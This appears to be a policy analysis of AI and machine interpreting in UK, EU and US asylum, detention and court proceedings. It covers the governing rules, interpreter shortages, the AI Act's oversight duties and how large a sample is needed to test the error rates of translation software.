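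A member of Parliament asked how the Home Office had assessed automated translation tools for asylum decisions. The minister replied that the department "does not currently use AI or automation for interpreting or translation purposes" (Norris, 2025, *Asylum*). The minister added that it was exploring the technology and wouldn't sacrifice accuracy to speed up decisions.

Norris's statement of 18 November is hard to reconcile with a letter that another minister, Katz, had sent to a peer after the October debate, about the translation devices available to people in immigration detention. Norris may have meant only the asylum decision process, or the Home Office may not have counted devices that its contractors operate. In either case, "not used for asylum decisions" would have been more accurate than "not used".

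The Home Office's *Interpretation services and use of translation devices* (2026), a June order to staff and contractors, now sets out quite detailed rules for these devices.

| Situation in detention | What staff may use |
|---|---|
| General conversation, welfare check, informal question | An approved device |
| Reception, if an interpreter is unavailable or would cause undue delay | An approved device as a last resort, then the same conversation again with an interpreter |
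| Asylum screening interview, healthcare, age assessment | A professional interpreter, by phone or in person |
| Removal directions, casework decisions, bail conditions | A professional interpreter, by phone or in person |

This division is sensible and in some ways stricter than anything in US federal policy. Staff may not use internet or AI translation search engines under any circumstances. The Home Office also warns them that there is no industry standard for certifying the accuracy of translation devices, and that they shouldn't rely solely on manufacturers' claims. Centres must test devices before using them.

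The rule on repeating a reception conversation is especially useful. The interpreter checks what the device recorded, staff note any inaccuracies, and the detained person can add what she felt unable to tell a machine. If centres collected those corrections by language, the Home Office would have a count of machine errors in real immigration conversations, which almost nobody has.

The weak point is deciding when to switch from the device to an interpreter. Under the order, staff should call an interpreter if the device isn't translating effectively or if the person raises something sensitive, such as torture, self-harm or their legal case. As with any arrangement that keeps an interpreter on call, staff can notice when a translation is nonsense, but not when it is fluent and wrong. If the device turns "I don't want to live" into "I don't want to live here", the officer hears a complaint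 about the accommodation and has no reason to call an interpreter. The order lists welfare checks among the uses for devices, even though it recognises that people may disclose that they are at risk during informal conversations.

The regular checks don't address this problem. Contractors inspect at least 10% of devices each month to see that they work and are secure, and Home Office teams inspect 10% each quarter, mainly for privacy. Both make sure that stored conversations are deleted, which protects detained people's privacy but also removes the evidence of any mistranslation. Privacy justifies losing that evidence when the conversation was about menus, but not when it was a welfare check that went wrong.

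Rules help only if staff follow them. GDWG's *Access to Interpretation and Translation in Immigration Detention*, research by a charity that supports detained people, describes people being given untranslated documents. It also describes frequent reports of staff giving important information without an interpreter. In such cases, the device may be used where there would otherwise be no interpreter at all. That would be an improvement for simple messages, but staff might be tempted to use it for complicated ones too.

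The Home Office still relies on human interpreters for its asylum work. In March 2026 it updated its *Interpreter code of conduct and guidance*, which sets professional standards for the freelancers it hires. But it already uses generative AI on what those interpreters produce. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that one tool summarises asylum cases and another searches country information, and that claimants aren't told about this.

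These tools show how little human oversight a system can receive once it is in routine use, although they don't translate anything. According to the Open Rights Group, Home Office experts checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July and found higher error rates than in the pilot. Officials can compare a summary with an English transcript, an option they would not have with machine interpreting.

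### Court interpreting in England and Wales

Parliament has examined AI in court interpreting more closely than AI in asylum interviews. The House of Lords Public Services Committee opened an inquiry in 2024. In a transcript of its evidence, *Interpreting and Translation Services in the Courts* (2024), the legal technology expert Richard Susskind was asked whether AI could transform the service within two or three years, and he emphatically said no. He expected the technology to be largely free of problems by 2030, and warned against judging its future by its current faults.

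Models have improved greatly in the two years since Susskind made his forecast, which now looks cautious about the technology. His forecast for the courts looks about right, because the ministry still relies on human interpreters. Susskind noted that adoption depends on culture and regulation as well as on what the software can do.

The committee reported in March 2025 that for the most part courts couldn't yet use AI interpreting or translation, especially without a human interpreter overseeing it. But it saw large opportunities, and asked the Ministry of Justice to publish a funded plan within six months and to set up "exemplar courts" to test the technology.

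The ministry accepted the ambition but not the timetable. The courts minister wrote in *Government response to the Public Services Committee's report* (Sackman, 2025) that reliable AI interpreting in courts could take several years to develop. Judges would need to be involved in its use in court, and the ministry wouldn't introduce technology before knowing that it was "safe and robust". Her September letter, *Six-month update on interpreting services in the courts* (Sackman, 2025), confirmed that there was still no plan specific to interpreting. The technology first had to be proved reliable, and judges and everyone else involved in the courts had to accept it.

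#### A trial in eight prisons

The ministry has run one relevant trial, in prisons from March to August 2025. It used an AI system that interpreted conversations in around 100 languages and produced a line-by-line transcript. The trial began in six prisons and expanded to eight. The ministry chose buildings ranging from Victorian to modern to test the system in different conditions. Staff could use the system only for non-legal discussions.

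The restriction was right for a first trial, but it limits what the results can show. A prisoner asking about a visit uses short, predictable sentences and can ask again if the answer makes no sense, which a witness under cross-examination can't do. The transcripts could be more useful than the staff feedback the ministry planned to collect, because if they include both languages, qualified interpreters could count the critical errors in each one. In September 2025 the ministry was still evaluating the trial.

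#### Does the ministry know how good its interpreters are?

The ministry needs to know how accurate its human interpreters are to judge whether software is good enough for court, but the committee had low confidence in the ministry's data. Sackman defended the figures. In the last quarter of 2024, the service completed 53,133 requests and had a success rate of 96%. Complaints about the quality of interpreting amounted to about 0.01% of completed bookings. The ministry had no record of poor interpreting causing a mistrial or miscarriage of justice, and took this as a sign that quality was high enough.

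The success rate measures whether the service filled bookings, not whether the interpreting was accurate. The complaint figure represents roughly five to ten complaints in the quarter. Since defendants seldom learn of an interpreting error, that number is weak evidence of accuracy. If the ministry judged AI by the same measure, almost any fluent system would pass.

The ministry's quality checks are better evidence. A separate company, The Language Shop, sends assessors to a sample of bookings. The committee objected that assessors couldn't properly judge whispered interpreting or hearings in closed courts, such as family cases. The ministry replied that interpreters who work in closed courts could be assessed elsewhere, and promised to concentrate on higher-risk interpreters from October 2026. It didn't publish an error rate. If an assessor finds a serious problem, the ministry tells the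 court and the judge decides whether to inform the parties, so a defendant may never learn of it.

The comparison also depends on which human interpreter the software would replace. The committee found that people with qualifications as low as level 1, the bottom of the ordinary British scale, had interpreted in court. The new contracts set level 6, equivalent to a bachelor's degree, as the default for professional-level assignments and level 3 as the minimum for simpler work, such as hearings without evidence. The ministry expects fewer than 20% of bookings to be for this simpler work. Software might match a level 3 interpreter at a short procedural hearing long before it could replace a level 6 interpreter at a trial.

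#### The new contracts and actual use

New interpreting contracts were due to start in October 2026. According to EIN's *Ministry of Justice confirms new court interpreting contracts from October 2026*, thebigword kept the main contract for spoken languages, and Translate UK, Clarion UK and The Language Shop won the others. In a letter to the committee, *Contract award interpreting services in the courts* (2026), the Ministry of Justice presented the contracts as a response to the committee's criticisms.

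Suppliers must work with the ministry to develop and implement AI. This gives the ministry access to companies that know the work, but it creates a conflict of interest. The ministry pays the main supplier a fixed price to manage the service, so a supplier that replaced an interpreter with cheaper software could keep the difference unless the price changed too. Someone other than the supplier should test the software and decide which hearings may use it.

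Court staff have used AI translation without waiting for an official system. In October 2025, the Professional Interpreters Alliance reposted a report about a hearing at which a clerk played a Google Translate message to a defendant, Al-Aswad, then asked a prison officer to tell the prison about the change in circumstances and repeat the information to Al-Aswad with Google Translate. Repeating the information this way doesn't check the translation, because the same software will probably repeat any mistake. This is one incident, and the information wasn't testimony, but it shows that AI interpreting can be used in a court even when the ministry has no policy on it.

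Transcription has moved faster. *His Majesty's Courts & Tribunals Service to trial Justice Transcribe service* (So, April 2026) reported that the courts service would test its own AI transcription system in the Crown Court, which hears the most serious criminal cases. One aim is to give victims free transcripts.

### European Union law on interpreters

EU law gives suspects and asylum seekers firmer rights than US or British policy does. In criminal cases, Directive 2010/64/EU requires member states to provide interpreting during police questioning and at hearings for suspects who don't speak or understand the language, and to pay for it whatever the outcome. They must also supply written translations of essential documents, including charges, judgments and decisions to detain someone. Both the interpreting and the translations must be good enough to keep the proceedings fair, and suspects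 can complain if they aren't.

The directive doesn't mention AI, which leaves room for two readings. Its quality test applies to the result, so a government could argue that sufficiently accurate software meets it. But the directive also calls for states to try to set up registers of independent, appropriately qualified translators and interpreters, and to make sure that interpreters and translators respect confidentiality, which assumes that people do the work. The directive lets courts use videoconferencing, telephone or the internet unless fairness requires the interpreter to be present in person, but that provision is about the interpreter's location and doesn't address doing without one.

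The second reading is more convincing for live interpreting. For documents, the choice between the readings matters less, because a machine draft that a qualified translator has corrected against the original would satisfy both. In a 2021 judgment in a Hungarian case, the EU's Court of Justice held that states must take specific measures to ensure that interpreting and translation are of sufficient quality. A government that introduced software without testing it in the relevant languages would find it hard to show that it had taken such measures.

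For asylum claims, Regulation 2024/1348 has applied since 12 June 2026. Authorities must provide a publicly funded interpreter when a person registers and lodges a claim, and at the personal interview, if the two sides can't communicate properly without one. Officials may use a language other than the applicant's preferred one if she understands it and can communicate clearly in it. They must audio-record the interview, and applicants can point out mistranslations before the decision.

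These last two safeguards would be valuable whether a person or a machine interprets. In Spain, the Ixil speaker's lawyer would have the audio, but USCIS doesn't have to record any if the speaker applies from inside the United States.

Other immigration cases are less protected. The Czech draft bill that the International Federation of Translators opposed concerned residence proceedings, which are neither criminal cases nor asylum claims. A government can therefore introduce software first in cases where neither of these EU laws applies, even though a refused residence permit can also force someone to leave the country.

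### Is AI translation high-risk under the EU AI Act?

Most of the duties in the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the high-risk uses but doesn't mention interpreting or translation. It does include systems that help authorities examine asylum, visa or residence applications, including assessments of how reliable the evidence is. It also includes systems that help judges research and interpret "facts and the law". Here "interpret" means working out what the facts and the law mean, so it doesn't refer to court interpreting.

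Software that interprets an asylum interview arguably helps the authority examine the claim, because the officer bases the decision on its output. But Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for an assessment. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives "translation of initial documents" as an example of preparatory work.

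This example shouldn't be read to cover most asylum translation. A supplier could argue that it does, because the Act doesn't define "initial documents" and every translation is arguably preparatory, since somebody else makes the decision afterwards. But the recital justifies the exemption on the ground that preparatory work has very little effect on the assessment that follows. That is true of software that translates a cover letter so that an office can send the file to the right team, but not of software that translates the claimant's account of why she fled, where one wrong date can make her seem untruthful. Translating a police report is a borderline case if a qualified translator later retranslates it, and clearly high-risk if nobody does.

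The same reasoning applies more strongly to a live interview, which isn't a document and often determines whether the officer believes the claimant. Still, the supplier is the first to assess its own system, and it must document its reasons if it claims the exemption. Recitals help interpret a law but aren't binding, so courts will have to settle the doubtful cases.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on its supplier's duties. An asylum office that used an ordinary translation app for travellers in its interviews might therefore have to produce the tests and technical documents itself.

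#### What Article 14 would require

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, the agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

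Neither article states that the overseer of a translation system must know both languages. But a German official who knows no Tigrinya probably could not oversee machine interpreting from Tigrinya "effectively", whatever his training, because he could not tell when to press the stop button. On this reading, Article 14 would lead to much the same rule as EULITA's for live interpreting, whereas CEPEJ's vaguer phrase "appropriate human oversight" does not. A government could reply that testing and automatic alerts make the official's oversight effective enough, but that would depend on how many critical errors the alerts catch.

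Other duties would help claimants too. Suppliers must build the system to keep logs and state its accuracy in the instructions. Agencies that use a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people. A lawyer could then ask for the system's accuracy in her client's language, a figure no US rule clearly entitles her to. However, journalists couldn't look up asylum and migration systems as they did ICE's tool, because those systems are registered in a non-public part of the EU's database.

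The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for Annex III uses, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. An agency buying software now should work from the amended timetable but would be unwise to plan around a delay. An interpreting system bought this year will probably still be in use in 2028, and adding logs or an interpreter's stop control later is likely to cost more than specifying them in the contract. The 2024 text also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply, which could leave some claimants without the Act's full protection for several more years.

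## When no qualified interpreter can be found

If a claimant can't get a qualified interpreter, even unsupervised software might be better than having a cousin interpret, speaking in a second language or having no language help. This is the best argument for relaxing the associations' rule, but it is much stronger for some languages than for others.

### The case for using AI anyway

Samare Ali fled Togo and crossed the US border in January 2025 to seek asylum. Border agents detained him immediately, and he was still in detention 15 months later. His native language is Moba, and he speaks some French, but not enough to follow legal proceedings. In *Amended Petition for a Writ of Habeas Corpus*, his lawyer, Fenton (2026), told a federal court that the immigration court had failed to find a Moba interpreter for every one of his appearances, which had severely delayed his case. She asked for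 his immediate release. She argued that a bond hearing, at which a judge decides whether a detained person can go free while the case continues, would not be enough, partly because of the trouble finding an interpreter. This is one side's account, but it shows that a person may have to wait for an interpreter in detention.

Waiting can also hurt a person's case. In a brief to the Supreme Court, the American Bar Association (2026) argues that long detention makes it harder for people to present their cases and can push them into abandoning their claims. If Ali had received an adequate hearing in his first month, with software interpreting, he might have avoided more than a year in detention.

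Other people get no interpreter at all. Mission Local describes a speaker of a Mayan language who spent two months in a detention centre in Tacoma, Washington, without an interpreter to explain his legal documents. Brisbin (2026) reports in *Deaf migrants deported without access to sign language interpreters* that some deaf migrants couldn't understand the official actions that led to their deportation.

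The lack of qualified interpreters may affect many people. In *Deportation by Language*, Becker (2026) describes officials pressing speakers of Indigenous languages to continue in Spanish, and months of waiting for those who refuse. She cites estimates that between 10% and 44% of recent arrivals at the southern border speak an Indigenous language, though the 44% figure comes from interviews with only 39 people in two shelters. In immigration court data from 2000 to mid-2025, 83% of K'iche' speakers and 87% of Q'eqchi' speakers lost their asylum cases, compared with 74% of Spanish speakers.

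Those figures don't show how much of the difference comes from poor interpreting. Speakers of Mam, another Mayan language, lost only 50% of their cases. Becker explains that many of them live in Oakland and go before the San Francisco immigration court, which refuses far fewer claims than most. Differences between courts could also account for part of the gap between K'iche' and Spanish speakers.

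Some researchers defend limited use of AI because it can improve access. Writing in The Linguist (2025), Lucas Nunes Vieira of the University of Bristol calls an outright ban on machine translation "unfeasible and ill-advised". He describes a social worker who had to act on a report that a child might be in danger but couldn't find a Nepali interpreter in time. The social worker used Google Translate and relied on English-speaking family members. Both were risky, especially if a relative had something to hide, but waiting another day was also risky for the child.

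An immigration court rarely needs an interpreter urgently. If a detained man speaks Moba, the court knows this for weeks or months, so it has time to look for an interpreter in another state or country. The argument for using AI in an emergency is stronger in the first hours after an arrest, when an officer needs to know whether somebody is ill or has left a child at home.

### How scarce are interpreters?

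*Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice* (Austin, 2026) reports that fewer than 30 full-time interpreters serve all the courts in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county had 34 in 2014. An older article with figures up to 2018, *On Trial in a Language You Don't Speak* (Jin), reported that about 66 cases a day needed an interpreter at the Daley Center, one of the county's busiest courts. Seven interpreters regularly worked there, so each had to cover more than nine cases a day.

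The chief judge's office said at the time that it had enough interpreters and provided one on request. The interpreters' union disagreed and listed 26 occasions since April 2018 when none was available. At one hearing, a friend who spoke a little English tried to help an Arabic-speaking defendant but interpreted only when the judge asked the defendant a question, and the court found the defendant guilty.

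Neither side was neutral, and the union's list was incomplete. But even if the true number were several times 26, it would be a tiny share of the roughly 58,000 interpreting sessions in the county's courts in 2018. The shortage there probably led to rushed interpreters and long waits far more often than to hearings with no interpreter.

In *Immigration Court Interpreters Unionize in North Carolina*, which is about the state courts despite its title, Pinto Ruiz (2026) quotes the interpreter Rudy Calderón as saying that only 40 certified interpreters cover the state's 100 counties. He says it isn't unusual for someone to come to court three times in a row without being able to plead guilty, receive a fine or close the case. Each time, that person loses a day's pay.

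Distance adds to the cost. The day before his interview, Calderón had driven 426 miles for a single case. The state pays interpreters half their normal rate for driving, so at his rate of $55 an hour, seven hours on the road costs the state about $195 before any interpreting.

A Wisconsin judge has also had to postpone hearings while officials looked for the right interpreter, and some people spend longer in jail before trial as a result, according to WPR. A Queens Daily Eagle article about the shortage in that New York borough is headlined *160 languages, 41 interpreters*.

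These are mostly state courts, where much of the interpreting is in Spanish. Their experience shows that courts struggle to find interpreters even for common languages, but not how long an asylum seeker waits for a Moba interpreter. The immigration courts could publish waiting times for every language, since they know when someone requested an interpreter and when one appeared.

### One bond hearing, seven options

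The table compares the options for an immigration judge who wants to hold a bond hearing for a man in Ali's position. The ratings are judgements, because nobody has tested these arrangements against one another in Moba.

| Option | Accuracy | Independence | Confidentiality | Delay | Can someone find errors later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a qualified Moba–English interpreter | Best | High | Professional duty | Possibly months | Yes, with a recording and another Moba speaker |
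| Qualified interpreter by video from elsewhere | Nearly as good on a clear line | High | Professional duty, if the line is secure | Days or weeks | Yes, as above |
| Relay through French | Fair, with two chances of error | High, if both are professionals | Two people hear everything | Days or weeks | Yes, and any French speaker can check half of it |
| Untrained Moba speaker, or a relative | Unknown | Doubtful | Weak in a small community | Perhaps days | Yes, if the court records both languages |
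| His own French, with a French interpreter | Limited by his French | High | Professional duty | Very little | Only partly |
| Software for Moba | Unknown, probably poor | No personal ties, but someone chose the product | Depends on the contract | None, if a product exists | Yes, with full records |
| No interpreter | None | Not relevant | Not relevant | None | There is nothing to check |

Relay through French is probably his best realistic option. French is Togo's official language, so professionals who work between Moba and French should be easier to find than ones who know Moba and English. To limit the errors that relay adds, CEPEJ says both interpreters should see the case file, share a glossary in advance and sit where they can see each other. A video link between Togo and California would make it harder, though not impossible, for them to see each other.

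When no qualified interpreter can be found for a man's first language, relying on his French may look safer than it is. Reviewers could use a recording to check whether the French interpreter translated his words correctly, but not whether he chose the wrong French word for what he meant. If he says *cousin* because he can't think of the word for a more distant relative, checking the interpretation against the recording won't reveal the mistake.

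In a relay, software could interpret between French and English while a person interprets between Moba and French. AI has the most data for the French–English half, but using it there would save little, since French interpreters are among the easier to find.

Poor translation software can be worse than no interpreter, because it can hide a failure to communicate that a judge could otherwise see. CalMatters (2025) reports on a deaf Mongolian asylum seeker in a detention centre near San Diego. A federal judge, Dana Sabraw, ordered officials to provide a Mongolian Sign Language interpreter and to redo assessments of his mental health and his fear of returning home. If officials had held those assessments through an app that produced fluent English, the file would have contained what looked like his answers, and his lawyer would have had to prove that they were wrong.

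### Could CEPEJ's rules for exceptional cases cover a machine?

CEPEJ's Guideline 4 sets out what a court may do when it can't find a qualified interpreter within a reasonable time. The court should look beyond its own register, for example to interpreters who work remotely or in other countries, or to universities and professional networks. In one of CEPEJ's examples, a court in Vienna can't find a Somali interpreter and appoints an authorised one in Berlin to work remotely. In another, a court searches at home and abroad for a Tigré interpreter, finds nobody and turns to a bilingual member of the community.

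The court should check the person's competence and independence, and note in the case file why it made an exception and what safeguards it used. CEPEJ doesn't mention software among the exceptional measures, but its list only gives examples.

Several of the safeguards would also work for a machine interpreter. Short questions at a moderate pace help speech recognition software as much as they help a nervous volunteer. An agency can also test software in Moba months before a hearing, whereas a court that finds a volunteer on the morning of the hearing has a few minutes to assess him. The agency can reuse the test results for other Moba speakers until the developer changes the model.

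The check on competence is harder to apply to software. CEPEJ suggests a short conversation with the proposed interpreter, questions about basic legal concepts, and attention to whether communication during the hearing seems coherent. These steps would soon expose a volunteer with poor English. Software would sound fluent even when its interpreting was wrong, so someone who speaks Moba has to assess it. A court that can reach such a person should first ask whether they could interpret the hearing themselves, although a few days of testing by that person might help many later claimants.

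Software has no family ties in the claimant's village, which is an advantage over using a neighbour as the interpreter. But its independence also depends on who supplies it. Homeland Security is the opposing party at a bond hearing, so if it supplied the software, it would control how the judge heard the other side. The court should choose and run the system itself.

CEPEJ wants courts to avoid untrained interpreters for vulnerable people and sensitive subjects wherever possible. The same caution would keep untested software out of most asylum testimony, where people describe torture, rape or the death of a relative.

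For a bond hearing, a court could add a further safeguard by making any decision against the claimant provisional. If the judge releases him after a machine-interpreted hearing, he leaves detention sooner than if he had waited for an interpreter. If the judge refuses, the claimant should get a new hearing as soon as the court finds an interpreter, and nobody should use his machine-interpreted answers to attack his credibility. The government might object that a mistranslation could also free someone dangerous, so it could have the same right to ask for a new hearing. This wouldn't work for a final asylum decision, because a judge who had already heard a garbled account might find it hard to forget.

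### Sorting uses by stakes and reliance

Most conversations in a courthouse or detention centre take place outside hearings, and many of them are trivial. Vieira sorts uses of machine translation by how much is at stake and how heavily people rely on the output. The examples in this table apply his framework to immigration cases.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Light reliance on AI** | A clerk who speaks some Spanish looks up one word while giving directions | A bilingual lawyer checks a machine draft of a letter against the original |
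| **Heavy reliance on AI** | An officer asks a Tigrinya speaker whether he wants water | A claimant testifies through an app |

Heavy reliance on machine translation is most dangerous when the stakes are high, but Vieira doesn't treat light reliance as safe in those cases either. For instance, someone who distrusts an interpreter might check the conversation with a translation app. If the two versions differ, a listener who knows only English can't tell which is right and may trust the worse one.

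Spulak, in the National Center for State Courts' guide, lists three uses outside the courtroom that may be acceptable:

- telling people where things are in the building
- gathering information to refer someone to legal services or another organisation
- getting a broad view of a person's situation, to work out what language help and other support she needs

The third would need tighter limits in an asylum case. A woman asked a general question about her situation may start to explain why she fled. If the app reduces her answer to "she came to find work", a note of it could later contradict her testimony. Staff could ask only about her language, dialect and urgent needs, and keep the answers out of the evidence.

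Spulak warns that a simple exchange can quickly become complex. Suppose a woman at an immigration court window asks through an app which floor her courtroom is on. After the clerk answers, she mentions in passing that she has moved house. The move matters because the court sends hearing notices to the address on file, and a judge can order her deportation if she doesn't turn up. She then asks whether she can come back another day because her son is ill. After about a minute of conversation that never felt like legal advice, she is asking how to postpone a hearing, and a wrong answer could make her lose the case.

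Spulak wants courts to write down when an exchange stops being simple and what staff should do next. "Complex" is too vague for a busy clerk. Staff could more easily follow a rule that they must call an interpreter whenever someone mentions a date, an address, a form, an illness or a fear. The app could display a warning when it recognised one of those subjects, but it would still miss some cases because it might mistranslate the word that should have triggered the warning.

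Many workers already use these tools without any such rule. The Chartered Institute of Linguists' *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts* reports Vieira's 2024 survey of 2,520 UK professionals, 33% of whom had used machine translation at work without a linguist's input, most often to talk to someone in the same place. Google Translate was by far the most common tool, and more than half of users reported using personal devices. Machine translation had never come up in workplace training for 72% of respondents.

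More than 80% of the respondents worked in health and social care, so we can't tell from the survey how many police officers or court staff use these tools. Users were highly satisfied, but most people can't judge a translation into a language they don't speak.

The survey also complicates the access argument. English and Polish was the most common language pair, followed by pairs with Romanian and Arabic. This partly reflects who lives in Britain, but interpreters do exist for these languages. Staff may not have been able to get one quickly enough, or may have found the phone easier. Vieira warns that a last resort can easily become the first option.

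Official use looked much rarer in American courts. Spulak reports that only one of the eleven state language-access managers who answered a survey said their state used any machine translation, and only for captions in English. Yet dozens of county courts in California have used a translation app at counters. California may not have answered the survey, or state managers may not know what local clerks use.

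Courts can avoid some use of AI by preparing translations in advance. At a meeting in the UK Parliament in June 2025, Federico Federici of University College London said that AI may be the only option for urgent messages, but that he saw no excuse for going without professional translation of predictable ones. The need to explain a bond hearing is predictable, so an immigration court could pay a Moba speaker once to record an explanation, along with instructions for changing an address or asking for a postponement, and play the recording to every Moba speaker who needs it.

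### Would better pay and video calls close the gap?

Interpreters' organisations reply that low pay causes much of the shortage, and there is good evidence for this in common languages. The Circuit Court of Cook County's *OCJ*, a job notice for a Spanish interpreter, lists a starting salary of $65,357, or $70,137 after certification. In North Carolina, certified interpreters earned $40 an hour in 2007, and those with the regular certificate now earn $45. US consumer prices rose by about 40% between 2007 and 2022, so the rate would have had to reach roughly $56 an hour to keep up. Calderón says it should have doubled to match inflation, which is too high.

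In Northern California, staff interpreters walked out in San Francisco and Oakland in October, and *Court interpreters set to walk off the job* (Bradley, 2026) reported another walkout planned for 17 November. Federal court interpreters reportedly earn at least 35% more (Barmann, 2026, *Court Interpreters Stage Walkout In SF, Other Counties*). In KQED's *State Court Interpreters Go on Strike in Oakland Over Pay* (2026), the union's negotiator says the state courts leave jobs unfilled and then go over budget on private contractors, who often cost more. If she is right, part of the shortage results from how the courts choose to spend their money, though she said this during pay talks. A strike also leaves people without an interpreter that day.

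Higher pay could bring trained Spanish interpreters back to the courts within months. It might also persuade one of the few people with the right languages to interpret Moba, but no salary would produce a dozen more people with those languages.

Remote interpreting helps sooner. A video call would have saved Calderón his 426-mile drive, and a court that needs a rare language can look for an interpreter anywhere in the world. But the Queens Daily Eagle mentions line delays and audio faults that interrupt hearings. The Northern California union wants to limit remote interpreting in all twelve counties it covers, and Solinsky Duryea (2026), in *S.F. court interpreters set to walk out today over 'unfair labor practices'*, reports complaints about the quality of remote interpreting. Those complaints may be justified, but limits on remote work would also protect local jobs. Interpreters' organisations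 can't offer remote interpreters as the answer to shortages while restricting their use where no local interpreter is available. An exception for languages that no staff interpreter speaks would resolve most of this conflict.

Even a remote interpreter has to understand the claimant's variety of the language. The immigration lawyer Armida Mendoza told Fresnoland (2026) that she had a detained client from an Indigenous community in Guerrero, Mexico, and had tried several organisations to find an interpreter who spoke his variety. He was having severe asthma attacks without access to his inhaler. Somebody could reasonably have used any available tool to ask him about the inhaler, in Spanish if necessary, while the search continued for an interpreter who could explain his case.

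The associations' best reply is that AI is weakest in the languages where interpreters are scarcest, such as Moba and Ixil. AI is much better in Spanish, but a court that pays enough and books early can usually find a Spanish interpreter.

The access argument is therefore most convincing for languages in between, such as Turkish or Vietnamese in a rural county, for which software has plenty of training data but the nearest interpreter may be hundreds of miles away. Even then, an interpreter can usually join by video with a few days' notice. An interpreter can later repeat and correct most conversations that can't wait that long, such as asking a new detainee about his medicine.

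## What would have to be shown before oversight is reduced

An agency could reasonably stop checking every AI interpretation in a language once a test shows that the software makes no more critical errors than qualified interpreters do in the same interviews. It would also have to keep enough interpreters to reverse the decision. Nobody has published such a test for asylum interviews. The professional bodies want trials and reviews, but none of them says what result would lead it to relax its rule.

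### What the professional bodies say about the future

EULITA comes closest to asking for a test by calling for pilot studies in the relevant language combinations. But it gives no sample size or pass mark, and it doesn't say that a successful pilot would end the need for a qualified person to check the output.

The National Center for State Courts wants regular re-evaluation. Spulak advises courts to decide the languages and settings in which staff may use software, and to store inputs and outputs for audit. A court that followed this advice would collect the right evidence, but Spulak sets no threshold for acting on it.

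The International Federation of Translators, NAATI and Hlavac (writing for AUSIT) set no conditions for reducing human oversight. The Federation wrote in 2024 that AI needs professional oversight "both now and for the foreseeable future", and NAATI wants a certified practitioner to supervise any high-risk use. Hlavac, however, counts "regularly auditing" a tool as human oversight, so by his definition a court could keep human oversight while checking only a sample of its hearings.

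Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL, 2025) says the human "is – and will continue to be – essential", partly because errors get harder to spot as AI improves. This is a good reason to check carefully but a weaker one to check everything forever, because rarer errors also do less harm in total. Sabine Braun of the University of Surrey, a contributor to the same publication, wants researchers to develop safe systems that work without a linguist when no professional is available or affordable. She expects the idea to be controversial.

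If the professional bodies don't set conditions for reducing oversight, governments will probably set their own, perhaps on a supplier's advice. According to MultiLingual's *Inside the AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit*, organisations already have to make these decisions without clear standards. The SAFE AI Task Force (2025) has begun publishing checklists to help them choose between AI, a human interpreter and a mixture of the two.

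### A test in real interviews

Suppose USCIS wants to know whether a product can interpret asylum interviews for Spanish speakers from Guatemala. With the claimants' consent, human interpreters could do the interviews as usual while the software interprets the same audio. Nobody would hear the software's output, so no claim would depend on it. The test would include the bad telephone lines, crying and long pauses that conference recordings leave out, and it would produce a human and a machine version of every utterance.

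The agency should report results separately for each language and dialect, including the Spanish of people whose first language is Ixil.

At least two bilingual experts, independent of the supplier and the interpreters, should then compare both versions with the recording. They need a written definition of a critical error, and shouldn't know which version is the machine's.

The result of an evaluation can depend heavily on which experts check the translations. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had 13 professional translators re-examine English–Russian translations from a yearly competition. The original annotators had spent a median of 34 seconds on each passage and found 0.65 errors per passage. The professionals spent more than six minutes and found 4.66. On a weighted count of errors, the human translation ranked first of eight under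 the original annotators but third under the professionals, behind two machine systems. A supplier that paid for quick checks could therefore report, in good faith, an error rate many times too low.

Even careful experts miss translation errors. In *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026), three professional linguists independently marked 600 English–Russian translations, and one expert found on average 65% of the severe errors that another had marked. Some of the gap is probably disagreement about what counts as severe, which should matter less for clear errors such as a wrong date. If the 65% figure applied to legal and immigration proceedings and the experts' misses were independent, two experts would together find 1 − 0.35², or about 88%, of severe errors.

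A silent test can't show how a mistranslated answer changes the officer's next question. To learn that, the agency would need to run practice interviews in which volunteers and officers rely on the software, and then real interviews under live monitoring.

Each model update needs a new test, because an update that improves average quality may still introduce a new error. The agency can limit the cost by running the new version on the stored recordings and having the experts review only the sentences whose translation changed. It should not share those recordings with the supplier, who could otherwise tune the product to them. The contract should also forbid updates that the agency hasn't approved.

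### How many utterances does the test need?

If the software makes a critical error in a share *p* of utterances, and the errors are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* utterances is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the agency needs a sample so large that software with exactly that rate would get through it without an error at most 5% of the time:

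0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

That is about 3,000 utterances with no critical error, or five interviews of 600 utterances each.

Passing this test wouldn't make an unreviewed interview safe. At a rate of 1 critical error in 1,000 utterances, an interview of 600 utterances has about a 45% chance of containing at least one. Lowering that chance to 5% would require a rate of about 1 in 11,700. Showing that rate would take about 35,000 utterances, or 58 interviews, without a critical error.

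A test that allows no errors can also reject good software. The table shows larger samples that allow some errors but give the same 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. It also shows how often software with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass.

| Critical errors allowed | Utterances needed | Chance that the better software passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 92% |
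| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |
| 3 | 7,800 | 99% |

The agency has to choose a row before it starts. It should also limit the number of attempts. Software that only just fails the standard has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so a supplier that submitted 20 such versions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one approved.

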